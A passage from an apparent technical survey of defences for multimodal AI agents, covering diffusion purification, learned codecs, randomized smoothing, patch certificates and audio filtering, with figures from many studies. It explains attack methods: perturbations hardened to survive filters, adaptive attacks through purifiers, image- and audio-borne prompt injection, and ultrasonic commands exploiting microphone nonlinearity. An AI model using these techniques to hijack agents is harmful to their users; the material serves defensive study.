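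The rest of the measured robustness comes from randomness, which makes a good attack harder to find. Different noise draws changed the output about 170 times as much as differences between the inputs did. Liu and Wei cite a test in which the attacker controlled for the draws and DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 16.8%. That figure is too pessimistic for a real system that draws fresh noise for every image, because an attacker can't know the noise in advance. But it suggests that an attack that averages over the noise better could lower the figures in the table further.

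Liu and Wei's distances are a problem for an agent that reads text in images, because moving a picture away from its original can change the text even when the attack fails. A purifier's performance also depends on the pictures its diffusion model was trained on. Du and colleagues used CIFAR-10, which contains pictures of animals and vehicles, to test a purifier trained on photographs of food. Its robust accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 35.5% for the same kind of purifier trained on CIFAR-10. A purifier trained on photographs may therefore not work as well on screenshots of forms.

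### Learned compression as a purifier

A learned image codec is a faster alternative. One neural network compresses the picture and another reconstructs it. Designers can train the codec only to stay close to the original pixels, or they can also reward it for reconstructions that look real. A codec trained for realism may discard the exact texture of a tree's leaves and then draw new, plausible leaves.

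Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Keep It Real* that this realism makes attacks harder. They tested codecs in front of an ImageNet classifier with an attack budget of 4/255. Raising the adjustable realism of one codec, CRDR, from low to high increased robust accuracy against their best ten-step attack from 16.3% to 34.5%, compared with 5.2% for JPEG. Part of the gain came from better pictures, since clean accuracy rose from 46.0% to 61.7%. But the share of clean accuracy retained under attack also rose, from about 35% to 56%.

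Ten steps are few for an attack. When Räber and colleagues ran 400, the high-realism codec kept 19.2% and the low-realism one 7.7%. Most of the decline came early, and going from 200 to 400 steps lowered the high-realism figure by less than a percentage point, so the attack was probably close to its limit at this perturbation budget. At 8/255, however, the high-realism codec kept only 6.5%, so realism helps but doesn't make a codec safe against an attacker who knows about it.

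The study also contains a clear case of gradient masking. A codec called Hyperprior kept 78.9% accuracy under the 400-step attack, far more than any other codec. Replacing its gradients with random numbers made no difference, so the attack had been getting no useful information from them. When Räber and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the codec and used that network's gradients, accuracy fell to 1.0%.

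Codecs do best on speed. CRDR processed 100 images in 1.5 seconds on one graphics card, while the improved diffusion purifier that Lee and Kim proposed took more than an hour. Against a ten-step attack at 4/255, CRDR's robust accuracy was 35.9%, fairly close to the purifier's 42.2%. But CRDR greatly reduces clean accuracy, and when Räber and colleagues used it to preprocess images for 11 classifiers that were already robust, all 11 became less accurate. They tested only classification of photographs, where invented details such as leaves are harmless, but a codec might also draw plausible but wrong letters.

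### A perturbation that makes models refuse

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Leave My Images Alone*, tested DiffPure on a vision-language model, but in their study the attacker uses the purifier. Their tool, ImageProtector, lets people add a perturbation of at most 8/255 to their photographs before posting them, which makes a model refuse to answer questions about the picture. Average refusal rates across six open models ranged from 86% to 95%, depending on how well the owner had anticipated the questions. A hostile website could use the same technique to stop an agent from working.

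One DiffPure step cut the refusal rate from above 90% to below 20%, and two steps cut it almost to zero. The model's accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 82% with one step and 78% with two. Inference took 8.0% longer with one step and 13.1% longer with two. But weak random noise did about as well, with almost no refusals and an accuracy of around 80%. Since Shao and colleagues hadn't optimised the perturbations to survive a filter, we can't tell from their result whether purification is worth the extra inference time against an attacker who expects a filter.

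An agent that purifies every image would also remove perturbations that owners had added to protect their images. The agent can't tell from the pixels alone whether a perturbation is an attack or a protection.

### Purifying what an agent sees

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, November 2026) compares purifiers with simpler filters on the kind of input agents receive. The study gave an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B two tasks. In TextVQA, it answers questions about photographs that contain text. In the other task, it sees a 960×540 page from a simulated web shop and has to choose the product named in the search box. The page shows five cards, each with a photograph, a number, a price and a rating, so the agent has to recognise the product from its photograph.

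Lin and colleagues' diffusion model works on 256×256-pixel images. Existing purifiers usually shrink the input to fit, which on the shop page reduces each 176×176 product photograph to about 47×83 pixels. Lin and colleagues instead cut the input into overlapping 256×256 tiles, purified each tile at its original resolution and blended the edges.

They applied this mainly to a purifier called Divide-and-Conquer (DC). It uses a noise level of 0.4 in the 15% of the picture where the model's vision encoder is most active, and 0.2 elsewhere. The original takes 200 denoising steps, and a shortened version, DC-4, takes four.

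On TextVQA, DC-4 lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points when the input was 256×256, and by 4.0 points when the input was split into tiles. The drops were 41.5 and 5.9 points on 1,000 further questions, and 16.5 and 3.0 points in the shop. Much of the damage that earlier studies attributed to purification may therefore have come from shrinking the image.

The 4.0-point figure also depends on a vote. Purifying the same photograph twice gives two slightly different pictures, which can lead to different answers. DC-4's loss was 4.0 points when the agent answered from each of 20 purified copies and the most common answer was used. The average loss with a single copy was 10.8 points, which is a better guide for an operator who can process only one. Voting over purified copies can also give a provable guarantee, which is the aim of *DensePure* (2022).

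Even with tiling, DC-4 lowered the TextVQA score of an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by about 26.5 points, while shrinking the input lowered it by 58.8. In the shop, DC-4 lowered that model's score by only 2.5 points. An operator whose agent reads text has to measure the loss on that agent.

### Perturbations built to survive a website

Real shops may shrink and compress sellers' photographs, so Lin and colleagues also tested a larger perturbation budget of 64/255 and optimised the perturbations to survive random compression, rescaling, noise and blur. People could see these perturbations but still recognised the products at least as well as in unaltered photographs. The attacker could alter the photograph of one wrong product, and knew the agent's model but not the filter. Without a filter, the agent chose the attacker's product on 37 of 60 pages.

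To compare filters fairly, the researchers set each simple one to the strongest setting that lost no more than DC-4's 3.0 points. DC-4 then kept 85.0% robust accuracy, while JPEG at quality 60 and a reduction to 3 bits per colour each kept 40.0%, and random noise kept 33.8%. With only 60 pages, DC-4's figure could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 93%, but its lead over these filters is too wide to be chance. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% but lost 7.5 points.

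This result is very different from the ImageProtector test, where random noise matched DiffPure. The likely reason is that these perturbations were optimised to survive simple filters. Against PRAC, the attack on shopping agents described in the previous section, JPEG and blur kept at least 95% on the same pages with the smaller budget of 8/255.

The gap between DC-4 and the simple filters is smaller when the website recompresses photographs. After Lin and colleagues shrank each attack photograph to half size, compressed it and enlarged it again, DC-4 kept 90.8% and the simple filters up to 68.3%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the same treatment reduced the gap from 50.0 to 13.3 points. An operator who knows that a site recompresses every photograph therefore has less to gain from a purifier.

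DC-4 also worked against perturbations of up to 8/255 on TextVQA, where it kept 87.6%, compared with 22.8% for the undefended agent. JPEG at quality 20 kept 66.9% when the attacker had prepared for qualities down to 60. It kept 57.1% when the attacker had prepared for qualities down to 10, without knowing that the filter was JPEG.

### Choosing the noise level

A simpler purifier that applies the same noise level everywhere shows how the level affects cost and protection. These are the results in the shop against the hardened perturbations:

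| Noise level | Clean cost | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 points | 31.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 points | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 points | 83.3% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 points | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 points | 83.3% |

Most of the gain in protection comes between 0.1 and 0.2. Beyond 0.3, the purifier destroys so much of the image that the agent makes more mistakes unrelated to the attack, so robust accuracy falls too.

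Ideally, a purifier would use strong noise only where there is an attack, and several are designed to do this. DC adds more noise in the region where the vision encoder is most active, but removing this feature from DC-4 made no clear difference to clean or robust accuracy. SSNI estimates a suitable noise level from each input. On attacked pages, its average estimate was 0.048, which adds noise of about 21 brightness levels against a perturbation of up to 64. SSNI kept 56.7%, while a fixed level of 0.175 that lowered clean accuracy by the same amount kept 75.0%.

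SSNI's estimate was too low because a broad, smooth perturbation looks like ordinary picture content. Adding one to a photograph raised the estimate by only about 1%.

### An attacker who knows about the purifier

Lin and colleagues then let the attacker compute gradients through the filter on the exact page the agent would see. The accuracies when the attacker lacks this knowledge differ slightly from those above because they cover a wider set of prepared attacks.

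| Filter | Clean cost | Attacker doesn't know the filter | Attacker knows the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4+ | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Fixed noise level of 0.2 | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Random noise, 16 levels | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |

When the attacker knows about the defense, JPEG and random noise lose most of their protection. DC-4 loses 30 points but still does better than JPEG or random noise did when the attacker didn't know about them.

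All the figures in the last column are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack might lower them. The bounds are especially loose for purifiers, because the gradient has to pass through every denoising step on every tile and the noise changes each time. Lin and colleagues ran 60 rounds of attack with two noise draws per round. On 20 pages, they continued to 180 rounds and added a restart. Accuracy with the fixed noise level fell from 95% to 80%, so the shorter attack had clearly not finished. DC-4's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 95%, but it was far higher on these pages than on the full set, where it was 57.5%, so the check doesn't show how DC-4 would do on harder pages.

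DC-4+ differs from DC-4 only in using a final noise level of 0.30 instead of 0.20 outside the region of high activity, which covers most of the page. Relative to what remains of the picture, that noise is about 1.7 times as strong. The purified result therefore depends less on the pixels the attacker controls, and each gradient the attacker computes is noisier. The first effect is real protection, but a more patient attacker may overcome the second. Lin and colleagues didn't run their longer attack on DC-4+, so its 80.8% is promising but less well tested than the figures for DC-4. The stronger noise also lowers clean accuracy by a further 2.3 points.

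### The attack and the evidence are in the same place

Purifying only part of the screen would take less computation. To test whether this could work, Lin and colleagues measured which parts the agent's decision depends on. When they blanked out the photograph of the product the user wanted, accuracy fell to 21%, about the same as guessing among five products. Blanking out a wrong product's photograph left accuracy at 93.5%. On TextVQA, a perturbation limited to the letters succeeded on half of 50 images, or 64% with further attempts. A perturbation limited to an equally large area without text succeeded on one image in 21.

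The accuracy lost on clean images came from the same small areas. Purifying only the product photographs lowered accuracy about as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else lowered it by 0.8 points. On TextVQA, purifying only the tiles with text lowered accuracy about as much as purifying every tile. Leaving the rest of the screen unpurified can therefore save computing time, but it preserves very little accuracy. The previous section suggested filtering product photographs separately so that names and prices stay sharp. This should still help where the agent relies on that text, but the product cards in this shop had no names.

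The purifier doesn't have to remove the perturbation completely. With DC-4, most of the energy of a broad, smooth perturbation remained in the photograph after purification, but the agent usually chose correctly. As in Liu and Wei's measurements, a purified picture can be visibly wrong and still lead to the right answer.

### Time, and what the study leaves open

On a shop page, making one purified copy took 1.05 seconds with DC-4 and 45.6 seconds with the 200-step version, using high-end graphics processors. The two versions reduced performance on clean images by almost the same amount and had almost the same robust accuracy. The agent used four copies for each shop decision, so DC-4 adds about 4 seconds if it makes them one after another. A TextVQA photograph took 1.41 seconds per copy, so the 20-copy vote needs about 28 seconds of purification, and the agent has to answer 20 times. An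 operator can make the copies in parallel, but that needs more hardware.

Lin and colleagues tested only models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and each test consisted of a single decision. Larger models might read purified text more reliably, or might depend on finer detail that purification removes. The effect on longer tasks is uncertain even without an attack. If errors are independent, as in the earlier calculation, a loss of 3 points per step leaves 54% of 20-step tasks intact. On a separate set of pages, DC-4 lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point, which would leave 82% intact. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true loss per step could be several points or close to zero.

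The study also doesn't test typographic injections. Purification would probably remove small, very faint text, but a purifier that leaves a product label readable will do the same for an injected sentence of that size.

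## Certifying the answer with randomized smoothing

A better attack may lower any accuracy figure for a purifier under attack. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, gives a figure that no future attack can lower, as long as the attacker's change stays below a certain size. That size is very small for the images that agents read.

### A vote over noisy copies

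The standard version comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. They make many copies of an image, add fresh random noise to each, and have an ordinary classifier label every copy. The most common label is the answer. They proved that this answer stays the same under any change to the image shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

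Here σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each colour value, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. R is the certified radius, measured as a Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in every colour value.

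With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16.

The formula has a geometric explanation. The possible noisy copies form a cloud of points centred on the image, in a space with one dimension for each colour value. Changing the image moves the whole cloud. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can change only a little, however erratic the classifier is. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to the move separates the two labels. The winner's share then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. In the example, the share drops from 99% to 91% after a change of length 0.5, to 63% after 1.0, and to 50% at 1.16, where the winner can lose. Since a classifier could have this boundary, nobody can prove a larger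 radius from p_A and p_B alone.

The proof makes no assumptions about the classifier, so it works for a network of any size. Gradient masking can't inflate the result, because the certificate doesn't depend on an attack failing.

In practice, the defender has to estimate p_A from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the label and 100,000 more to find a value that p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence. This took 110 seconds per photograph. With fewer copies, the radius is smaller even if the vote is unanimous. If n copies all agree, the defender can only conclude with the same confidence that p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius to 0.55σ with 20 copies, 1.50σ with 100, 2.46σ with 1,000 and 3.81σ with 100,000. With fewer than ten copies, even a unanimous vote doesn't establish that p_A is above 0.5.

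Voting without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and was right for 65% of ImageNet photographs. The system gave no answer for 12% of the photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause this with a change shorter than R by pulling the vote towards a tie. That could stop an agent from working, though it wouldn't give the attacker control.

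### What the radius covers on a screen

The radius of 1.16 applies to the change across the whole picture, where each value runs from 0 to 1. Changing n values by ε each produces a change of length ε√n, so small changes to many values can exceed the radius. The table shows the length of a change of 8/255 to every value, and the noise needed to certify against it when p_A is 0.99.

| Picture | Colour values | Length of the change | σ needed |
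|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 photograph | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| 224×224 photograph | 150,528 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| 960×540 screenshot | 1,555,200 | 39.1 | 16.8 |

For the screenshot, the standard deviation of the noise would be about 17 times the difference between black and white. If the attacker can alter only one 176×176 product photograph, as in the shop tests described earlier, the length of the change is still 9.6. With σ = 0.5, if every value in the 224×224 photograph changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to 0.76 of a brightness level, which is less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

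Legible words are far outside the radius of 1.16. Turning a single white pixel black changes three colour values by 1 each, which is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, so the certificate doesn't cover even one black pixel. It can cover very faint writing, since letters 5 levels (out of 255) darker than the page can fill about 1,170 pixels before the change exceeds the radius.

A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is right. Suppose a page contains a sentence telling the agent to open a link, and the agent would open it in 99% of the noisy copies. The vote then certifies the click the attacker wanted, with the same radius of 1.16. An operator can't tell from a large radius whether the agent is obeying an instruction written on the page.

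### Whether different noise would help

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other limits on the attacker as naturally as Gaussian noise suits a limit on Euclidean length. For images, the most important of these other limits is the ℓ∞ limit, which caps how much each pixel value can change. Results in three papers from 2020 make a large improvement for this limit unlikely. Below, d is the number of colour values in the image.

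*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a lower bound on the noise a guarantee requires. If a noise distribution protects every possible classifier against a given per-pixel budget, its variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the colour values. The standard deviation must therefore grow with √d, as it does in the table. The constants in the proof are loose. For the screenshot, with a winning label 50 percentage points ahead, the theorem requires a standard deviation of at least about 2, while Gaussian noise needs 58. Another kind of noise might need less than 58, but even 2 is twice the full brightness range.

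Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that when noise is drawn independently for each value from the same distribution, the largest per-pixel budget it can certify shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. For the 224×224 photograph with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, their formula allows at most 2.3 brightness levels, about three times what Gaussian noise certifies. In their experiments on small photographs, the classifier's accuracy depended on the standard deviation of the noise and hardly at all on its shape.

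*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result, covering every noise distribution, including ones that vary from image to image. They proved that a certificate that uses only the label probabilities can't guarantee useful accuracy against per-pixel budgets larger than the order of 1/√d. A method that extracts more information from the classifier could escape this limit, but the one they cite was 100 times slower. Their proof is for two labels. It extends to current methods with more labels, which compare only the top two, but they leave open whether another kind of certificate could do better.

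All three results limit what a defender can prove. A smoothed model might still withstand larger changes in practice.

Cohen and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, arguing that a larger picture can tolerate more noise because it shows the same content with more pixels. Kumar and colleagues found this to be true when they compared the same small photographs at different resolutions. But when they compared 32×32 photographs with the larger ones in ImageNet, the Euclidean radius hardly grew, so the per-pixel guarantee shrank. People usually use higher resolution for tasks that need the extra detail.

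Reading a screenshot is such a task. Averaging blocks of 34×34 pixels would reduce noise with a standard deviation of 17 to 0.5, but it would also reduce the 960×540 screenshot to about 28×16 pixels. The operator could get the same guarantee by shrinking the screenshot to that size first. A 28×16 picture has 1,344 colour values, and changing each by 8/255 produces a total change of length 1.15, just inside the radius of 1.16. The full guarantee is therefore available for any question that can be answered from a 28×16 thumbnail, but nobody can read a price from a picture that small.

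### Removing the noise before the vote

Within these limits, the classifier can still be made better at handling noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model to clean each noisy copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as a single classifier in the proof. Cohen and colleagues had to train their classifier on noisy images, but this method uses existing models without further training.

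The table compares the two on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of photographs that the system labels correctly and certifies to at least the stated radius.

| Radius | Cohen and colleagues: certified (clean) | Carlini and colleagues: certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Denoising helps most at small radii. At a radius of 3.0, a specially trained classifier from 2021 had reached 23.4%, well above the denoised version. Carlini and colleagues suspect that under heavy noise the diffusion model invents details that belong to a different label. Running the denoiser once worked better than running it in the usual many steps, which add fresh noise each time and produce sharper but less faithful pictures. A multi-step method without fresh noise did better still on small photographs, raising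 one classifier's accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 64.0% to 73.0%. *DiffSmooth* (2023) adds a second, local smoothing step after denoising and reports higher certified robustness than eight earlier methods.

Denoising raises p_A for a given amount of noise but leaves the formula unchanged. At σ = 1.0, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from the classifier's usual 88.6% to 60.0%, and the screenshot needs 17 times as much noise. Time is another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on a high-end graphics processor. If that is the time for one noisy copy, the 10,000 copies they used for each certificate would take about four hours.

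### When the answer is a sentence or an action

A vote requires answers that a program can count. Labels are easy to count, but a vision-language model may describe ten noisy copies of a photograph in ten different ways. If it expresses the same correct answer in four equally common wordings, no wording gets more than 25% of the votes, and the certificate fails even though the meaning never changed.

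In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) deal with this by using another classifier to judge the outputs. The vote is then over the classifier's judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful. The theory allows for a limited rate of mistakes by the classifier. They also found that they could use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples with little loss, which makes certificates far more practical for large models. But the guarantee covers only what the classifier checks. If it checks only for harm, the invoice total in a reply could change from one copy to another without affecting the certificate.

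Votes on many actions are easier to count than votes on sentences. An agent that chooses from labelled items on a page outputs a label, and payments can be compared exactly by payee and amount. Emails are harder because their text can vary freely. An operator could hold the vote on the recipient alone, but then the certificate wouldn't cover the email's text. Each certificate covers a single decision, so a 20-step task needs 20 votes.

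### Voting over masked copies

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024) introduces SmoothVLM, a defence that uses randomized smoothing against attacks confined to a patch of the image. It masks, swaps or replaces a random share of the pixels in each copy, rather than adding Gaussian noise, and takes a majority vote. The paper's tests used 2 to 10 copies and altered 5% to 20% of the pixels.

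The paper calls SmoothVLM certifiable, but a vote this small can't give the kind of certificate that Cohen and colleagues derived. Even if all five copies agree, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above 25%. Any stronger guarantee requires assumptions about the attack, so the results of actual attacks matter more here.

*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CrossMPI, an attack that perturbs an image so that the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. In one test, the user asks whether any bicycles are visible, and the attack tries to make the model name an animal instead, specifically a cat. The researchers prepared the images on one open model, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, and tested them on that model and four others. The table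 averages the attack success rates over the five models for three collections of images.

| Defence | MSCOCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 90.3% | 73.9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16.5% | 29.7% | 26.0% |
| Random rotation up to 15° | 17.5% | 29.3% | 24.4% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9.4% | 18.1% | 17.8% |
| DPS | 29.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% |
| SmoothVLM | 0.6% | 1.7% | 6.4% |

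DPS asks the model about three crops of the image and uses the replies to guide its answer about the whole image. SmoothVLM, using five copies of the image with 20% of the pixels masked in each, did much better than the other defenses. Even when Yang, Yang and colleagues used other models to create the attack images, no attack succeeded against SmoothVLM more than 10.8% of the time.

However, the researchers didn't adapt these attacks to SmoothVLM. They prepared the perturbations to survive scaling, rotation, blur, noise and changes in brightness, but not masking followed by a vote. An attacker who expected masking could average over many random masks while preparing the image, but the tables don't show how well that would work.

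They also do not report accuracy on harmless images with the defences in place, so some of the apparent protection may come from damage to the picture. Such damage is a real risk with documents. The version tested turns masked pixels black, so about one pixel in five on a white page becomes as dark as the ink, and a decimal point would be hard to find among them.

### Certificates for one part of the page

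An attacker who controls a single picture on a page can change it completely but can't change anything else on the page. A certificate for patches fits this situation because it assumes a limit on where the attacker can make changes, not on how large they are. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) develops a method for producing such certificates.

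In one version, the classifier sees the image through a narrow vertical strip, with everything else hidden. It labels the image once for every possible position of the strip, and the most common label wins. If the strip is s pixels wide and the patch m pixels wide, the patch can appear in at most m + s − 1 of the views. Each of those could switch from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two votes. The answer is therefore safe if the winner leads by more than

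2 × (m + s − 1) votes.

In a photograph 224 pixels wide, with strips 20 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide affects at most 51 of the 224 views, so a lead of more than 102 votes is enough to certify the answer. The calculation involves no random sampling. The guarantee holds whether the patch contains a perturbation of any strength or a legible instruction, because the other views never include the patch. Patch certificates can therefore cover typographic injections that a Euclidean radius can't, provided that the words fit inside the patch.

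However, the classifier has to recognise the right answer from most of the strips. This may be possible when the evidence is spread over the image, as in a photograph of a forest, but not on the shop page described earlier. Hiding the photograph of the wanted product on that page had reduced the agent to guessing, and with a 60-pixel strip, a 176-pixel product photograph would appear in at most 235 of the 960 views.

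Hiding one whole photograph at a time doesn't solve this either. If a perturbation makes the agent choose the seller's product, the agent will choose it in every view except the one where that product's photograph is hidden. An honest product that matches the request produces the same pattern of votes, because each photograph is the only evidence about its own product.

### Why deletion works better for text

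With text, a defender can sometimes undo an attack by trying every possible deletion. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a defense against harmful requests disguised with extra tokens. It deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the attacker has added up to 20 tokens at the end, one of the 21 versions checked is the original harmful request. Erase-and-check is therefore certain to reject the disguised prompt if the filter would flag the original request.

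The number of checks this guarantee requires grows quickly if the attacker can insert tokens anywhere. Allowing for three added tokens in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751 checks, and each one adds a chance of a false alarm. The method also assumes that the harmful part of the prompt remains after the added tokens are deleted. This assumption suits jailbreaks better than prompt injection, where the harmful part is usually what the attacker added.

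Still, the defender can list the candidates, and one of them is the exact text from before the attack. A perturbed photograph has far too many possible originals to check.

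## Filtering audio

With sound, an attack can begin before there is any recording to filter, because a microphone can turn an inaudible signal into speech.

### From the microphone to the model

Sound moves a microphone's diaphragm, which produces a voltage. An amplifier strengthens the voltage, a low-pass filter removes frequencies too high to record, and a converter samples the result thousands of times a second. On a call or in a voice note, a codec then compresses the samples. The agent's software decompresses and resamples them, often to 16,000 a second, and passes them to the model. An attacker can play sound into the microphone through a loudspeaker, or supply a file and alter the samples directly.

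DolphinAttack (2017) entered at the first step. It played a tone above 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing, and varied the tone's strength in time with a spoken command. If x is the command and ω sets the pitch of the tone, the sound in the room is (1 + x) cos ωt, which contains nothing audible. But diaphragms and amplifiers aren't perfectly linear. As Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, explain, their output includes a small multiple of the square of the input, and

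(1 + x)² cos² ωt = ½(1 + 2x + x²)(1 + cos 2ωt).

The expanded right-hand side contains x by itself, which is the spoken command at its original pitch. The low-pass filter removes the ultrasound and leaves the command, so the recording contains speech that nobody in the room heard. DolphinAttack needed special ultrasonic equipment, but a later attack, NUIT, used ordinary loudspeakers.

Other early attacks changed the samples. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner computed changes to recordings that made DeepSpeech, a transcription program, output text of their choice. CommanderSong, from the same year, hid commands in music that another speech recogniser, Kaldi, picked up when the music was played aloud.

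An attacker can also give the agent an order in plain speech, through a video or a conference call, much as a typographic injection uses written text in an image. People nearby can hear the order too, so recent attacks are designed to hide it.

### Attacks on audio-language models

An audio-language model works from sound, without a transcript. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed short bursts of noise that made the model Qwen2-Audio output a chosen sentence, such as an order to send money. The noise worked every time when supplied as a file, but never when a laptop played it and a phone recorded it. After they prepared the noise to survive time shifts, background noise and missing frequency bands, it worked in all ten runs through the air. Telling the model to ignore background noise made no difference.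 The test used one laptop and one phone, the attacker had the model's weights, and an attack counted as successful if the model produced the words, even if it didn't complete the action.

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AudioHijack, an attack in which the attacker controls a recording, such as a meeting or a song, but doesn't know what the user will ask about it. The perturbation sounds like room echo. Across 13 open models, average success rates for different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%. Recordings prepared on open models also made commercial voice agents from Mistral and Microsoft misuse their tools in 41% to 65% of trials. The attack transferred better than the image perturbations did to closed models, but these agents were closely related to the open models,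 and the researchers sent them only recordings that had already worked on the open models. They supplied the recordings as files, so the results don't show whether the attack would work when played through a loudspeaker.

One model, SpeechGPT, resisted AudioHijack fairly well, with the attack succeeding 15% to 42% of the time. SpeechGPT converts sound into entries from a list of only 1,000, while the other two models that use only such entries have lists of more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues attribute the resistance to the short list, which gives an attacker less room for fine adjustments. However, SpeechGPT is also a weak model. In *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks through audio, it answered only 3.3% of spoken multiple-choice questions correctly.

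Some attackers don't need the model's weights. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plays an instruction while the user is speaking. They disguised instructions in ten ways, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion, fast speech and foreign languages, and tested 11 models with simulated tools. The attacks succeeded 49% of the time on average and 69% on Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27%, but it completed only 42% of harmless instructions without any attack, so some attacks may have failed because it follows instructions poorly. Most of these figures come from sound mixed by software. In physical tests, the attacks could still work at more than 2 metres, though the inaudible ones weakened most with distance.

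*Sirens' Whisper* tested ultrasound through the air more thoroughly. Ling and colleagues measured how microphones distort near-ultrasonic sound and shaped the signal so that a long jailbreak prompt would come out clearly. They played it through an ordinary loudspeaker at 17 to 22 kHz. Grok-4 failed to refuse in 78% of cases at 1 metre and 76% at 4 metres. 32 listeners did no better than chance at telling the attack from background sound alone. These were jailbreaks, with no user making a competing request, but the same channel could carry a prompt injection.

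### Removing frequencies and changing the sample rate

Converting a recording to 16,000 samples a second removes all sound above 8 kHz, including frequencies too high for people to hear, because that rate can't represent them. Speech remains understandable. Images have no such simple rule, because removing fine detail from a screenshot can also remove small text.

Software that lowers a recording's sample rate has to remove the high frequencies before it drops samples. The order matters here as it does when shrinking an image. If a recording has 48,000 samples a second and the software keeps every third one without filtering first, a 15 kHz tone turns into a 1 kHz tone, in the middle of the speech range.

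Done properly, this removes ultrasound from a video that the agent receives as a file. It doesn't help if a loudspeaker plays the same video to the agent's microphone, because the recorded command is already at the same frequencies as ordinary speech. The protection would have to act before the sound reaches the microphone's diaphragm and amplifier, and few agent developers control that hardware.

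Resampling can also disrupt perturbations within the speech range. When Sadasivan and colleagues changed the sample rate of their noise by 20%, the original file still worked every time, but the copy recorded through the air never did. Changes of 40% or more stopped both. The researchers also tried spectral gating, which turns down frequencies that seem to contain only background noise. At full strength, it stopped the recorded copy but let the original through 70% of the time, and at three-quarters strength it stopped neither.

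The researchers hadn't designed the noise to withstand these filters, but they expect that an attacker could. Their own experiments support this, since noise designed without accounting for time shifts failed after a shift, while noise designed to withstand shifts still worked. They also don't report how the filters affected ordinary speech.

A filter that changes the speed or pitch of a recording could also occasionally turn a request that the model would have refused into one it accepts. One attack in *JALMBench* makes 600 versions of a harmful request by varying speed, pitch, volume and background sounds. On average across 12 models, it succeeded for 88.9% of requests, compared with 21.5% for the unedited recordings. A single random edit by a filter is far less dangerous than these 600 attempts.

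### Re-encoding with MP3 or a neural codec

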